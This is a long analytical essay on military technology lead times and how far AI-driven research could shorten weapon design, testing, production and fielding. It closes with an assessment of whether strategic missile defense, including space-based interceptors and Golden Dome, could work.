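The atomic bomb was first used six years and eight months after the discovery of fission. The program was wasteful by peacetime standards. Its thermal diffusion plant, for instance, ran for about a year and closed within weeks of Japan's surrender. The program pursued several routes at once because no one knew in advance which would fail, and this made the wait shorter than any single route could have promised. The American lead lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949.

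### Polaris, a crash program in peacetime

Polaris took about as long in peacetime, so war can't fully explain these timelines. In 1955 the US Navy set up a Special Projects Office to put the Army's Jupiter missile to sea. Jupiter burned liquid fuel, which is dangerous in a closed hull, and it was far too big for a practical submarine. At a summer study in 1956, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that the weapons laboratories could make a much lighter warhead by the time a new missile was ready for it. The Navy bet on his forecast, and in December 1956 the secretary of defense let it drop Jupiter and develop Polaris, a smaller missile with solid fuel.

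After Sputnik, the Navy moved its target date for the Polaris missile from 1963 to 1960, partly by accepting a shorter range at first. The first version would fly about 1,200 nautical miles, and later versions would reach the original goal of 1,500. To save time, shipbuilders inserted a 130-foot section with sixteen missile tubes into an attack submarine already under construction. Test flights began in September 1958 and failed repeatedly until one succeeded in April 1959. USS *George Washington* fired two missiles from under water on July 20, 1960, and left on patrol with a full load on November 15.

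That is just under four years from approval, for a new missile, warhead, launcher, navigation system and type of ship. The haste led to a fault that was discovered only later. A safety mechanism in many of the early warheads tended to stick, which would have made them duds, and engineers did not fully fix it until the second half of the 1960s. An enemy could not have known this, so the submarines probably deterred as well as if every warhead had worked. The same would not be true of a weapon that has to win a battle or stop an incoming missile, because it has to work when used.

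Polaris also built on earlier work that its four-year development time doesn't include. The first nuclear-powered submarine had gone to sea in January 1955, and work on solid fuels and on inertial guidance, which tracks a missile's position from its own accelerations, was already well advanced.

### What the fast programs shared

The other quick cases in the table resemble these two. The Air Force developed a second intercontinental missile, Titan, at the same time as Atlas in case Atlas failed. The first two Atlas test flights ended in explosions in 1957, but the program continued and a flight succeeded that December. The Navy ordered production of the proximity fuze in January 1942 after a trial in which only about half the fuzes worked. Even at that rate, the fuze was very useful to gunners who had been hitting almost nothing.

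In each case a government paid for alternatives it might not need, began production or construction before testing had ended, gave the project priority for money and scarce materials, and did not cancel it when early tests failed. These choices depend on one another. Building a factory for an unproven design is much less reckless when the government is funding three designs rather than one. It can keep paying for three only if the project outranks nearly everything else, and few projects can have that priority at the same time. A country whose laboratories suddenly produced twenty promising weapons could not develop all of them this way.

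### Lasers, the slow case

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in May 1960, and the armed forces took an interest almost immediately. In 1973 the US Air Force shot down a drone with a laser. In 1983 a laser aboard a converted tanker aircraft disabled five air-to-air missiles in flight. By then it was reasonable to expect laser weapons in service within the decade.

Physical and logistical problems kept lasers from being fielded as weapons. The lasers with enough power were bulky machines that ran on chemicals or hot gas. The beam also has to stay on one spot, often for several seconds, while dust and moisture absorb part of it and the air it heats bends the rest. Even in clear air, the spot widens in proportion to range, so at five times the distance the same power is spread over twenty-five times the area.

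In 1996 the Air Force awarded the main contract for the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 with a chemical laser in its nose. The aircraft destroyed a ballistic missile in flight in February 2010, but the program ended within two years, after costing more than $5 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had told Congress in 2009 that the aircraft would need a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful to fire from a useful distance. Otherwise it would have to circle close to the launch site, inside enemy airspace.

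The first laser weapon that the US Navy sent on an operational deployment, in 2014, combined the beams of six commercial welding lasers to produce about 30 kilowatts, enough to use against drones and small boats. Israel used lasers to shoot down drones in its war with Hezbollah in 2024. These weapons are useful, but they serve a much more modest purpose than Cold War planners had in mind, and they arrived more than forty years after the first successful test against a flying target.

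The tests of 1973, 1983 and 2010 all succeeded, but they did not show whether the device would work at the required range, in bad weather, at an acceptable cost, and on a platform that could survive near the enemy. News that an AI-designed weapon had passed its first test would leave the same questions open.

### Two studies of the road from research to use

Single cases can illustrate almost any lead time, but in the 1960s the US Defense Department studied the question more systematically. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) examined twenty weapons and other military equipment, including Polaris, the Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each with the older equipment that had done roughly the same job, identified the new technology, and traced it back to "events",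 each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

In Project Hindsight, basic research undertaken to solve an assigned problem entered the development of a weapon about nine years after it was conceived. Some other advances took twenty years or more. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who launched and directed the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that even highly applied research often needed five to ten years before engineers could fit it in with all the other advances in a large system. The nine-year figure doesn't include the further time needed to complete, produce and field the weapon.

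The project also found that better weapons came from combining many innovations, few of which mattered much alone. This makes it less likely that a single discovery will yield a decisive weapon. The finding fits better with the idea of a broad research speed-up, since AI that improved a hundred components at once would supply the kind of advances that engineers in the 1960s had to combine.

The method largely determined the answer. The teams counted only research done after the Second World War and stopped collecting data in 1967, so they could not have found a delay much longer than twenty years. They also compared each weapon with its predecessor, which excluded whatever the two had in common, including nearly all of classical physics. These choices help explain why Sherwin and Isenson classed 91 percent of events as technology and 9 percent as science, with only 0.3 percent coming from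 science done without a practical goal. They said this result did not call into question the value of such science over fifty years or more.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that science, sponsored a reply. The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). All five began with research that had no application in view; for ferrites, this was crystal chemistry in 1895. Such research made up about 70 percent of the events the study traced and was most plentiful twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

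This answer also depends partly on how the studies were done. TRACES set no limit on how far back its researchers could look, but it ended each history when the product first appeared, which left out the engineering that followed. Each team classified events by its own judgment, and each study supported the kind of research its sponsor funded.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Project Hindsight mostly timed improvements to known kinds of weapon, while the other study mostly timed the arrival of new kinds of device. An army that wants a better missile can expect delays like those in Project Hindsight. For a weapon that surprises a rival because it rests on a new effect, the delay is probably closer to that of the electron microscope.

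Project Hindsight also found that the Defense Department started developing systems before all the science and technology they needed existed, a habit that has outlasted the Cold War. The department began work on the Bullpup missile, the C-141 transport and the Lance missile after receiving assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. But about 41 percent of the events behind Lance came after its development had started, as did about 60 percent of those behind Minuteman II. The report attributed the error to engineers' overly optimistic extrapolations from past experience.

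### How long it takes now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 of the costliest US weapon programs, together worth more than $2.4 trillion. For the major programs, the average time from program start to initial operational capability has risen to just over twelve years. Initial operational capability is the point at which some units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it, which is close to first service use in the table above. Programs usually start well after the underlying discovery.

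| Major US programs in GAO's 2026 assessment | Number | Average time from start to first capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already have an initial capability | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Do not yet have one | 17 | 149 months, by their own estimates |
| Have reported no date, or the date is classified | 15 | Unknown |

The true average is probably longer than twelve years. That figure leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of extensive delays. Eight others postponed tests, reviews or production decisions over the past year but kept their promised date for a working weapon, and GAO expects further delays.

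The Pentagon's faster procedure, called the middle tier of acquisition, is meant to produce a prototype or field a system within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Engineers grade maturity on a nine-step scale, and GAO generally wants step 7, at which a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programs entered at step 3 or 4. Of the eight programs that entered with immature technologies and remain in the middle tier, seven still have them. The F-15EX fighter, a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, needed little new science. It entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years.

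Like the Manhattan Project, the Navy's *Constellation*-class frigate program began construction before the design was complete. But the Navy had only one design, which kept changing, and no alternative under way. In November 2025, after more than five years of development, the secretary of the navy cut the program from twenty ships to two. GAO had advised the Navy to consider finishing the design before starting the second ship. That is sensible advice for an ordinary program, because starting production early saves time only when somebody is willing to pay for the mistakes.

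GAO's remedy is for programs to field a limited first version and improve it in stages, as leading companies do, instead of fixing every requirement years in advance. This approach resembles Polaris. In November 2025 the Pentagon adopted a strategy with similar aims. According to the strategy, there is still no fully funded procedure for assembling sensors, networks and weapons from commercial products within 24 months of a request from the field.

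China publishes nothing like GAO's assessment, so outsiders usually have to count from the first observed flight or launch. By that measure, China has been quick. Its J-20 stealth fighter flew in January 2011 and was in service by 2017. The American F-22 took about eight years to go from first flight to service, and the Air Force's version of the F-35 took nearly ten. The US Army successfully flew a hypersonic glider in 2011, more than two years before China's first known test. But China fielded its hypersonic DF-17 around 2020, and the Army did not complete a full test flight of its own weapon until 2024.

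Chinese designers seem to have accepted limited first versions, as the US Navy did with Polaris. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines while a Chinese one was still in development. But these few successes don't establish an average, because nobody outside China knows how long the projects ran before the first flight or how many others the government abandoned. They do suggest that twelve years reflects American procedures as well as engineering difficulty, and that a rival may not need as long.

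### The weapons that never arrived

Most of the weapons in the lead-time table are there because their success made them famous. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The project had powerful supporters, two competing engine designs and much new science, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Projects like this never enter service, so they don't lengthen the average lead time. The same table drawn up in 2010 would also have left out laser weapons, because they had not yet entered service.

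The larger studies also leave out failures. Project Hindsight started with finished weapons and worked backwards, so it could time only research that was eventually used. GAO's figures omit cancelled programs. The new ground control system for GPS could drop out this way. In late 2025, after more than thirteen years of development and over $7 billion in spending, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO also leaves out classified programs, and including them could raise or lower the average. The F-117, for example, entered service five years after its development contract and stayed officially secret for another five.

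A government has fielded a large new weapon in four years when most of the science was ready and the project took priority over almost everything else. Without those advantages, eleven or twelve years is a better starting estimate for the United States, and it applies only to programs that aren't canceled.

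## Which steps between design and fielding can AI shorten?

A major American weapon now takes about twelve years from program start to first capability, and AI will not speed up every part of that period equally. A weapon passes through design, prototypes, testing, factory building, production, and the training of crews. If each step waits for the one before it, the total time is

T = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + dₙ/sₙ

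where each d is the present length of a step in years and each s is the speed-up for that step. The table applies the formula to an imaginary 12-year program that spends three years each on research, engineering, testing and production.

| | Research | Engineering | Testing | Production | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Research and engineering ten times faster | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 6.6 |
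| Testing and production also twice as fast | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Suppose a 12-year program spends half its time on research and engineering and half on testing and production. If AI makes research and engineering ten times faster, the program still takes 6.6 years. Eliminating the remaining research and engineering time would save only another 0.6 years, while doubling the speed of testing and production would save three. A country with very capable AI might therefore gain more from a new test range than from a better model.

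In real programs, steps can overlap, as they did in the Manhattan Project, and they repeat, because a failed test sends the designers back to work. Suppose a missile goes through five rounds, each with three months of redesign and six months of testing, for a total of 45 months. Tenfold faster redesign cuts this to 31.5 months. If better predictions also reduce the number of rounds to three, the total falls to about 19 months. AI could thus save a lot of testing time without making any single test faster, but only if its predictions are good enough to prevent failures.

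### Design and prototypes

Design is slow largely because the parts of a weapon constrain one another. A heavier engine shifts the center of gravity, so the wings have to move, which may leave less room for fuel. Specialists can spend months recalculating and renegotiating. AI can run many of those calculations quickly and try thousands of arrangements, so design should be among the steps it shortens most.

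In 2023 a team at the China Ship Design and Research Center reported that AI had laid out a warship's electrical system in a day, a job that would take people nearly 300 days. In 2025 Wang Yongqing, a chief designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, said his team was using the language model DeepSeek in its work on new fighters. Outsiders can't check either claim, and neither shows that a ship or aircraft will enter service sooner. Speeding up the wiring layout 300-fold can save at most the time the layout used to take. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes a Chinese system that moves commercial AI into military use quickly, but he infers this from exercises and published doctrine because Chinese institutions are opaque.

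Building a prototype usually means waiting for molds, jigs and custom parts. 3D printing removes some of that wait, and it played a part in the best-known American claim of rapid development. In April 2025 Divergent (2025), a California manufacturer, announced that a cruise missile it had worked on with the missile company CoAspire had gone from "clean sheet to first flight" in 16 weeks. Divergent delivered the first fuselages, wings and fins in week 10. The plan called for complete missiles to enter ground tests by week 14, and a successful flight test followed. Divergent used AI-driven design software with 3D printing and robotic assembly, and its announcement doesn't separate the time AI saved from the time printing saved.

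The 16 weeks also leave out earlier work. According to Navy SBIR (2024), the Navy's small-business research program, the Air Force issued the contract for the missile in April 2023, and CoAspire was reusing components from a guided training round it had begun in 2020. Divergent says it started from CoAspire's missile design, so the clean-sheet design seems to have been mainly of the airframe.

Much work also remained after the flight. The announcement did not report a warhead test, accuracy, a production rate or a service date. CoAspire's *Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM®)* mentions test flights from an A-4 Skyhawk, a jet that US combat units no longer fly, and longer flights in the summer of 2025. In July 2026, CoAspire (2026) said that the Air Force was still evaluating the missile for its program to buy cheap missiles in bulk, and that development included integrating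 it with Air Force aircraft. Yet *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present*, a Daily Signal opinion article by three former senior US officials, cites this missile and then claims that "weapons systems are fielded in weeks rather than years".

Divergent has since helped produce a prototype even faster. Defense Daily's *Venom Prototype Flew 71 Days After Design Start* describes a jet-powered demonstrator that Divergent built with the startup Mach Industries. But engineers could build prototypes quickly long before AI. Lockheed completed the prototype of its first jet fighter in 143 days in 1943. Small teams can move fast when they have a free hand and the prototype doesn't yet have to withstand combat.

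The Air Force program that funded CoAspire's missile, the Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM), is better evidence of a real gain because it went well beyond a first flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances standoff cruise missile program with live-fire test* reports that a missile in the program detonated a live warhead on January 21, 2026, less than 16 months after the first contract. The Air Force didn't name the maker. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Missile Program Could Pair with Air Force’s Affordable Munitions Push* reports that ERAM entered production 14 months after the first contract. That is very quick by Pentagon standards, but ERAM is a subsonic missile for fixed targets, and CoAspire's version relies heavily on commercial parts. Its schedule is therefore weak evidence of how long a weapon based on new physics would take.

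### Why tests are hard to hurry

Testing takes as long as it does partly because a single success proves so little. Suppose a buyer wants 90 percent confidence that a missile works at least 95 percent of the time. If every trial succeeds, the number of trials needed is

n = ln(1 − 0.90) ÷ ln(0.95), or about 45.

Requiring 99 percent reliability raises the number of test flights from 45 to 230. Each trial may require a range, a target, recording equipment and a repaired or new missile. AI can choose more informative trials and extract more from the data, but it can't reduce 45 flights to five unless engineers have other evidence that the missile works, such as component tests or a trustworthy simulation.

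Some conditions are also rare or slow to arrive. Ice may form on a wing only in certain clouds, and rocket propellant may crack after fifteen years in a bunker. Engineers can chill the wing in a chamber and heat the propellant to age it faster, but they have to assume the artificial conditions cause the same faults as the real ones.

An adversary makes prediction harder still by studying the weapon and changing its behavior in response. Ruzic argues that laboratory success is a poor guide to combat success when the enemy uses countermeasures that controlled tests can't reproduce. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. He writes that when operators report that its range is too short or its warhead too weak, the manufacturer's engineers respond within weeks. In July 2025, Ukraine invited Western manufacturers to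 test their systems in combat. Combat testing produces data that no peacetime range can supply, but it is of little use for a weapon that depends on surprise, because the enemy sees the weapon too.

Simulation has replaced full-scale tests most successfully in the care of nuclear weapons. Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, after more than a thousand of them, its stockpile stewardship program has checked the weapons in other ways:

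- Technicians take apart a sample of warheads each year and look for aging or defects.
- At Los Alamos, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock warheads as they implode, with other materials standing in for the nuclear fuel.
- In Nevada, scientists use explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium that never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- Supercomputer programs combine these results with the records of past explosions, and the laboratory directors report each year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

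The method works because scientists use it only to check whether age or a replaced part has changed a design that exploded successfully in the past. They can run the program on an old test, compare the result with the measurements, and correct the program.

Scientists at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory in California that supports stockpile stewardship, relied on simulations that went beyond the available data. They expected to achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the laser delivers, by 2012, but did not do so until December 2022. Shortly before that success, they used a machine-learning model that combined simulations with results from earlier shots to estimate the chance of ignition at above 70 percent. The AI prediction was useful, but it depended on data from a decade of experiments.

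Conventional weapons programs have replaced less of their testing. GAO found in its July 2026 assessment that only 4 of 48 programs had or planned a full digital twin, a computer model of the whole system that continually updates with data from the real one. The same number planned to test, or had begun testing, a complete digital prototype in a simulated battlefield. But at least 30 of 41 programs had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions. Officials from an Army air-defense program told GAO that digital models take significant time to build, validate and connect to older systems. Secrecy adds to the delay. The program for a new nuclear cruise missile had trouble linking its design data because classified computers are not connected to other networks.

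The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 addresses some of these delays by calling for more test ranges, equipment and testers, with fewer officials overseeing them. It also directs buyers to give priority to weapons that arrive sooner, even when they don't meet every requirement. More ranges would shorten the wait for a test without weakening the evidence. But if less oversight means fewer tests, troops may be the ones who discover the faults, as could have happened with the early Polaris warheads. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* reports that the Pentagon has begun extending faster purchasing methods to a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile and some missile-defense programs, where a hidden fault would matter a great deal.

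### Factories and production

Before production can begin, someone has to find a site, obtain permits and power, order machine tools that may take a year or more to arrive, and prove that the finished line makes parts to specification. AI can plan the layout and program the robots. But a company won't build the plant unless it expects orders, and the Pentagon has often cut munitions purchases to cover shortfalls elsewhere. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* therefore proposes larger and longer contracts. A government can make that change without AI, but it has to commit the money.

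ERAM has now reached this point. Militarnyi's *US Seeks Manufacturers for Over 1,000 ERAM Missiles Developed for Ukraine* (2026) reports that in November 2026, more than two years after the program's concept stage, the Air Force was looking for companies to mass-produce the missile. It wanted the first deliveries within three months of a contract and more than 1,000 missiles within 15 months, or about 80 a month once deliveries began. CoAspire says the broader program for cheap missiles aims for 28,000 in its first five years, if Congress pays for them. That is about 470 a month, nearly six times the ERAM rate. Quwa, a defense news site, lists three companies with missiles in that program, so production could be split among them.

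CoAspire can assemble a printed airframe without special tooling and change its design without rebuilding the production line. But a missile also needs an engine, a guidance system, a fuze and a warhead, and CoAspire depends on 56 direct suppliers. Monthly output can't exceed the supply of the scarcest part.

Production of solid rocket motors is hard to speed up. Workers mix an oxidizer, usually ammonium perchlorate, with aluminum powder and a rubbery binder, pour the mixture into a casing, and let it harden for days. They then X-ray the motor for cracks and bubbles, since a flaw can make it explode. Safety rules keep the buildings far apart, which makes a plant hard to expand. For years the United States had only one domestic producer of ammonium perchlorate. An explosion in Nevada in 1988 had destroyed one of the two plants operating then. AI could spot flaws in X-rays and control the mixing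 more precisely. It could also propose a propellant that hardens faster, but engineers would have to test the new motor again.

A shortage of specialized parts can delay a weapon even when the final assembly line has spare capacity. In 2024 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries could have made more Patriot interceptors in Japan, but it didn't have enough seekers, the devices that guide the interceptor during its final approach. Boeing makes them in the United States and had to expand its plant first. AI may help a government map its suppliers and notice such a shortage years earlier, but someone would still have to build a second seeker plant.

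Shipyards have all these problems and a shortage of experienced workers. GAO reports that the first Columbia-class submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. The bow section and the turbine generators were among the parts that arrived late. In December 2025 the US Navy said that new planning software had cut one scheduling task at the submarine builder Electric Boat from 160 hours of manual work to less than ten minutes. That is nearly a thousand times faster, but the task used to take one person only four working weeks. Better schedules could save much more time than that if they keep welders from standing idle, but the Navy's figure covers only the scheduling.

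### Crews, doctrine and budgets

A finished weapon still needs people who can use and repair it, and commanders who know what to do with it. Simulators and AI tutors can speed up individual training. Units also have to practice together, which requires enough of the new weapons. Commanders often change their plans after an exercise goes badly.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks advocates of rapid transformation underestimate this stage. In an interview in Schneider's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he objects to the assumption that a government has adopted a technology once someone has made the breakthrough. He fears that American companies could lead the world in AI while the US government lags in adopting it because of its bureaucracy, its budget system and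 the relationship between the president and Congress. China might reach the same technology later but put it to use sooner.

Horowitz can imagine that AI on the scale of "10,000 Einsteins" could bring better stealth materials, batteries for laser weapons, or ways to find submarines, though he thinks it is hard to know in advance which would arrive and when. His objection matters most for the last terms of the formula. If a budget takes two years to approve, it adds two years no matter how quickly an AI finishes the design, unless the government changes how it approves budgets.

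### Software on weapons already in service

Software can skip most of these steps if the hardware is already in soldiers' hands. In the same interview, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, says drone operators in Ukraine told him that elite pilots hit their targets 70 to 75 percent of the time, while average pilots managed perhaps 15 to 20 percent, partly because Russian jamming cuts the link during the final approach. With AI that recognizes the target and steers the drone over the last few hundred meters, the hit rate rose above 80 percent after about half an hour of training. The AI therefore saved training time as well as improving the weapon. These are field reports rather than results from a controlled trial, but a gain that large would be hard to miss.

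The Pentagon is trying to use this difference. In March 2025 it made a separate, faster procedure the preferred way to buy the software in its weapons. The U.S. Air Force buys the autonomy software for its new drone aircraft separately from the airframes, and six companies are competing to supply it, according to the service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force could then install better autonomy software without waiting for a new aircraft. It still expects that buying just over 150 of the aircraft will take until the end of the decade.

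Some military software is slow to field. The long-delayed ground control system for GPS was mostly software, but it had to control satellites that millions of users depend on, so a faulty update could have done enormous harm. New code also can't add a sensor to a weapon. AI steering works on a cheap drone because the drone carries a camera and a small processor, or has room for them. Software is still the most likely source of a sudden military gain, but the hardware in service limits how large the gain can be.

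### The two clocks

The main argument of Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos rests on the difference between fast and slow steps. They describe defense planning as keeping two clocks synchronized, one for the pace at which a country develops and fields its defenses and one for the pace of the science and technology available to its enemies. As the second clock advances, weapons can lose their value. The German U-boat was lethal in its time but would not be today. Intercontinental missiles would make less sense if someone built the missile shield that President Reagan sought in the 1980s.

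Generous and colleagues argue that AI will speed up science while submarines and warheads still take a decade or more. They also doubt that the past pace of science is any guide to its future pace. An analyst in 2010 or 2015 could have said that AI might surprise everyone, but would have had no sound basis for predicting the next few years' advances in protein folding, weather simulation and materials.

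The weak point in this argument is that the enemy also has slow steps between design and fielding. If both sides need twelve years to field large hardware, faster science gives both sides more ideas than they can use. Generous and colleagues guess that adversaries are using AI agents, or soon will, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military technology breakthroughs every week. If even one in a thousand deserved a physical test, dozens of new candidates would need testing each week.

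The argument is strongest where the attack is quick to field and the target is slow to change. An algorithm that detects submarines in data from existing sensors could be fielded within weeks, while the submarines' designers might need ten years to alter the hull. Building a huge new sensor network would give them much more warning.

Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing systems will always be possible, let alone quick enough. They would rather prepare many different means of retaliation and keep inventing new ones, so that no single discovery could disable them all. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilizing arms race. Developing more designs would also lengthen the wait for test ranges and factories, unless the government expanded those first.

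## Could AI-driven research make defense against strategic missiles work?

A shield that stopped long-range nuclear missiles would come close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, because rivals could no longer threaten to retaliate against its cities. The United States has pursued one for more than 65 years, at a cost of about $400 billion in 2020 dollars, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The study examined a small attack by North Korea, using either a single intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or ten launched in quick succession. It concluded that U.S. defenses have little ability to stop such an attack and will probably still have little fifteen years from now. It left out Russia and China, whose forces are much larger and more sophisticated.

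### Three chances to hit a missile

An ICBM launched from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. The defender can attack it in any of three phases of its flight, each of which presents a different obstacle.

A missile's boost phase, when its engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so the target is easy to see. But the defender has to detect the launch, work out where the missile is heading and reach it before the engines stop. An interceptor on land, at sea or in the air usually has to start within about 500 km of the intercept point and fly at 5 km/s or more. The American Physical Society modeled the Hwasong-18, a North Korean missile with fast-burning solid fuel, launched from the north of the country. It found no safe place at sea from which even a 5 km/s interceptor could protect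 Boston. The remaining option is to put interceptors in orbit, where they can pass over any country but spend most of their time away from the one launching the missile.

In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defender may have time for more than one shot, and a few interceptor bases can cover a whole country. But without air to slow it down, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and put the warhead inside one of them.

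In the terminal phase, the warhead falls back through the atmosphere and hits its target in less than a minute. Air resistance removes the lightest decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. Interceptors have to be based close to the target, so each battery protects only a small area, such as a city or a military base. The defender therefore needs batteries near everything it wants to protect, while the attacker can concentrate on a few targets.

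### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose an attacker sends N warheads and the defender takes n shots at each, with probability p that any one shot destroys its target. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the expected number of warheads that get through is

N(1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 warheads, p = 0.9 and n = 3, the expected number that get through is 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1. The chance that none gets through is (1 − 0.001)^1,000, or about 37 percent. So a defender with 3,000 interceptors, each 90 percent reliable, would probably still suffer at least one nuclear explosion. A fourth shot at every warhead would raise the chance of stopping them all to about 90 percent.

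A defender that could see whether each shot had worked would need far fewer interceptors. It would fire 1,000, then about 100 at the warheads that survived, then about 10 at those still left. This requires sensors that can confirm a kill and enough time between rounds to use them.

The calculation is optimistic because real failures often have a common cause. Suppose the sensors mistake 2 percent of the warheads for decoys, so the defense fires none of its three shots at them. About 21 warheads get through instead of one, and the chance of stopping them all falls below one in a billion. Firing ten shots at each target instead of three would still let 20 through. A design flaw shared by every interceptor has the same effect.

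### The defense that exists

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system now deployed to protect the continental United States from ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle that steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by collision. The system hit its target in 11 of the 20 intercept tests held between 1999 and 2024.

If each shot has a 55 percent chance of hitting, four independent shots give a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. The operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they couldn't rule out, so they could engage about ten objects. A single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing balloons could use up the whole stock of interceptors.

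The tests were also easier than an attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for the difference. The system has never faced several missiles at once.

The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, saying the full system has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. In 2020 a Navy ship also destroyed an ICBM-range target, again in favorable conditions. But showing with 90 percent confidence that the ground-based system is 95 percent reliable would take 45 successful tests in a row. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, so the series would cost at least $9 billion, and at the present pace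 it would take over fifty years.

Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done better. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, about 60 of its ballistic missiles launched and flew without failing, and the defenders seem to have stopped 60 to 80 percent of them. That was a success against conventional explosives aimed mainly at air bases, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, a dozen or more would have got through.

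### Interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in space could attack missiles in the boost phase, before any decoys appear. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes and can't hover over North Korea, so the defender needs enough satellites to have one nearby at every moment.

The American Physical Society estimates that it would take about 1,600 orbiting interceptors to guarantee that one is within reach of a single missile. It assumes that satellites detect a Hwasong-18 30 seconds after launch, that computers need another 15 seconds to plan an interception, and that the last chance to hit the missile comes at 165 seconds, which leaves 120 seconds for the interceptor to reach it. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km/s covers about 400 km in that time. A circle of that radius is about a thousandth of the Earth's surface, so full coverage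 would take roughly a thousand interceptors even if the circles didn't overlap, and they have to overlap to leave no gaps.

If an interceptor can travel twice as far, the defender needs only a quarter as many. The Hwasong-15, an older missile, is much easier to stop because its liquid fuel burns for nearly five minutes, which gives interceptors time to travel farther.

| Attack from North Korea | Interceptors if the system fires at once | Interceptors if people get 30 seconds to decide |
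|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s together | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s together | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers are for a system that fires once at each missile, has no interceptor failures, and leaves Alaska and the northernmost cities of the other states unprotected. But fresh interceptors move into place about every 200 seconds, so missiles launched further apart than that don't add to the total.

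Building faster interceptors wouldn't help much. The ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass is e^(Δv/vₑ), where Δv is the speed it gains and vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, about 3 km/s for solid fuel. Raising Δv from 4 to 8 km/s increases the ratio from about 3.8 to 14.4. At the same acceleration, the interceptor's reach grows from 400 to 640 km, which cuts the number needed from 1,600 to about 625. But each interceptor weighs nearly four times as much, so the total mass in orbit rises by about half. AI may find a better propellant, but the energy in chemical bonds limits how much better it can be.

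The United States considered such a system in the 1980s. Brilliant Pebbles, which grew out of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, originally called for about 10,000 small interceptors, each able to find its own target. In the early 1990s the Pentagon scaled it down to deal with limited attacks, and the program ended in 1993, after Bill Clinton became president, without deploying any interceptors. AI Frontiers attributes the decision to cost, but the Soviet Union's collapse had also removed the main reason for the shield. We therefore can't infer from the program's end whether the interceptors would have worked.

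President Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with an order for what he later named Golden Dome. Ground-based Midcourse Defense is designed to defend against a small attack by a country such as North Korea, but Golden Dome is meant to stop missiles from Russia and China as well. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reports that in May he announced it would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term.

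The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of federal programs for Congress, gave a very different figure in May 2026, about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system with the capabilities in Trump's order. Interceptors in space make up about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. CBO's design has 7,800 of them, but they could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That number of interceptors lies between the American Physical Society's figures for ten liquid-fuel missiles and ten solid-fuel ones. CBO concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system and some missiles would reach their targets, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

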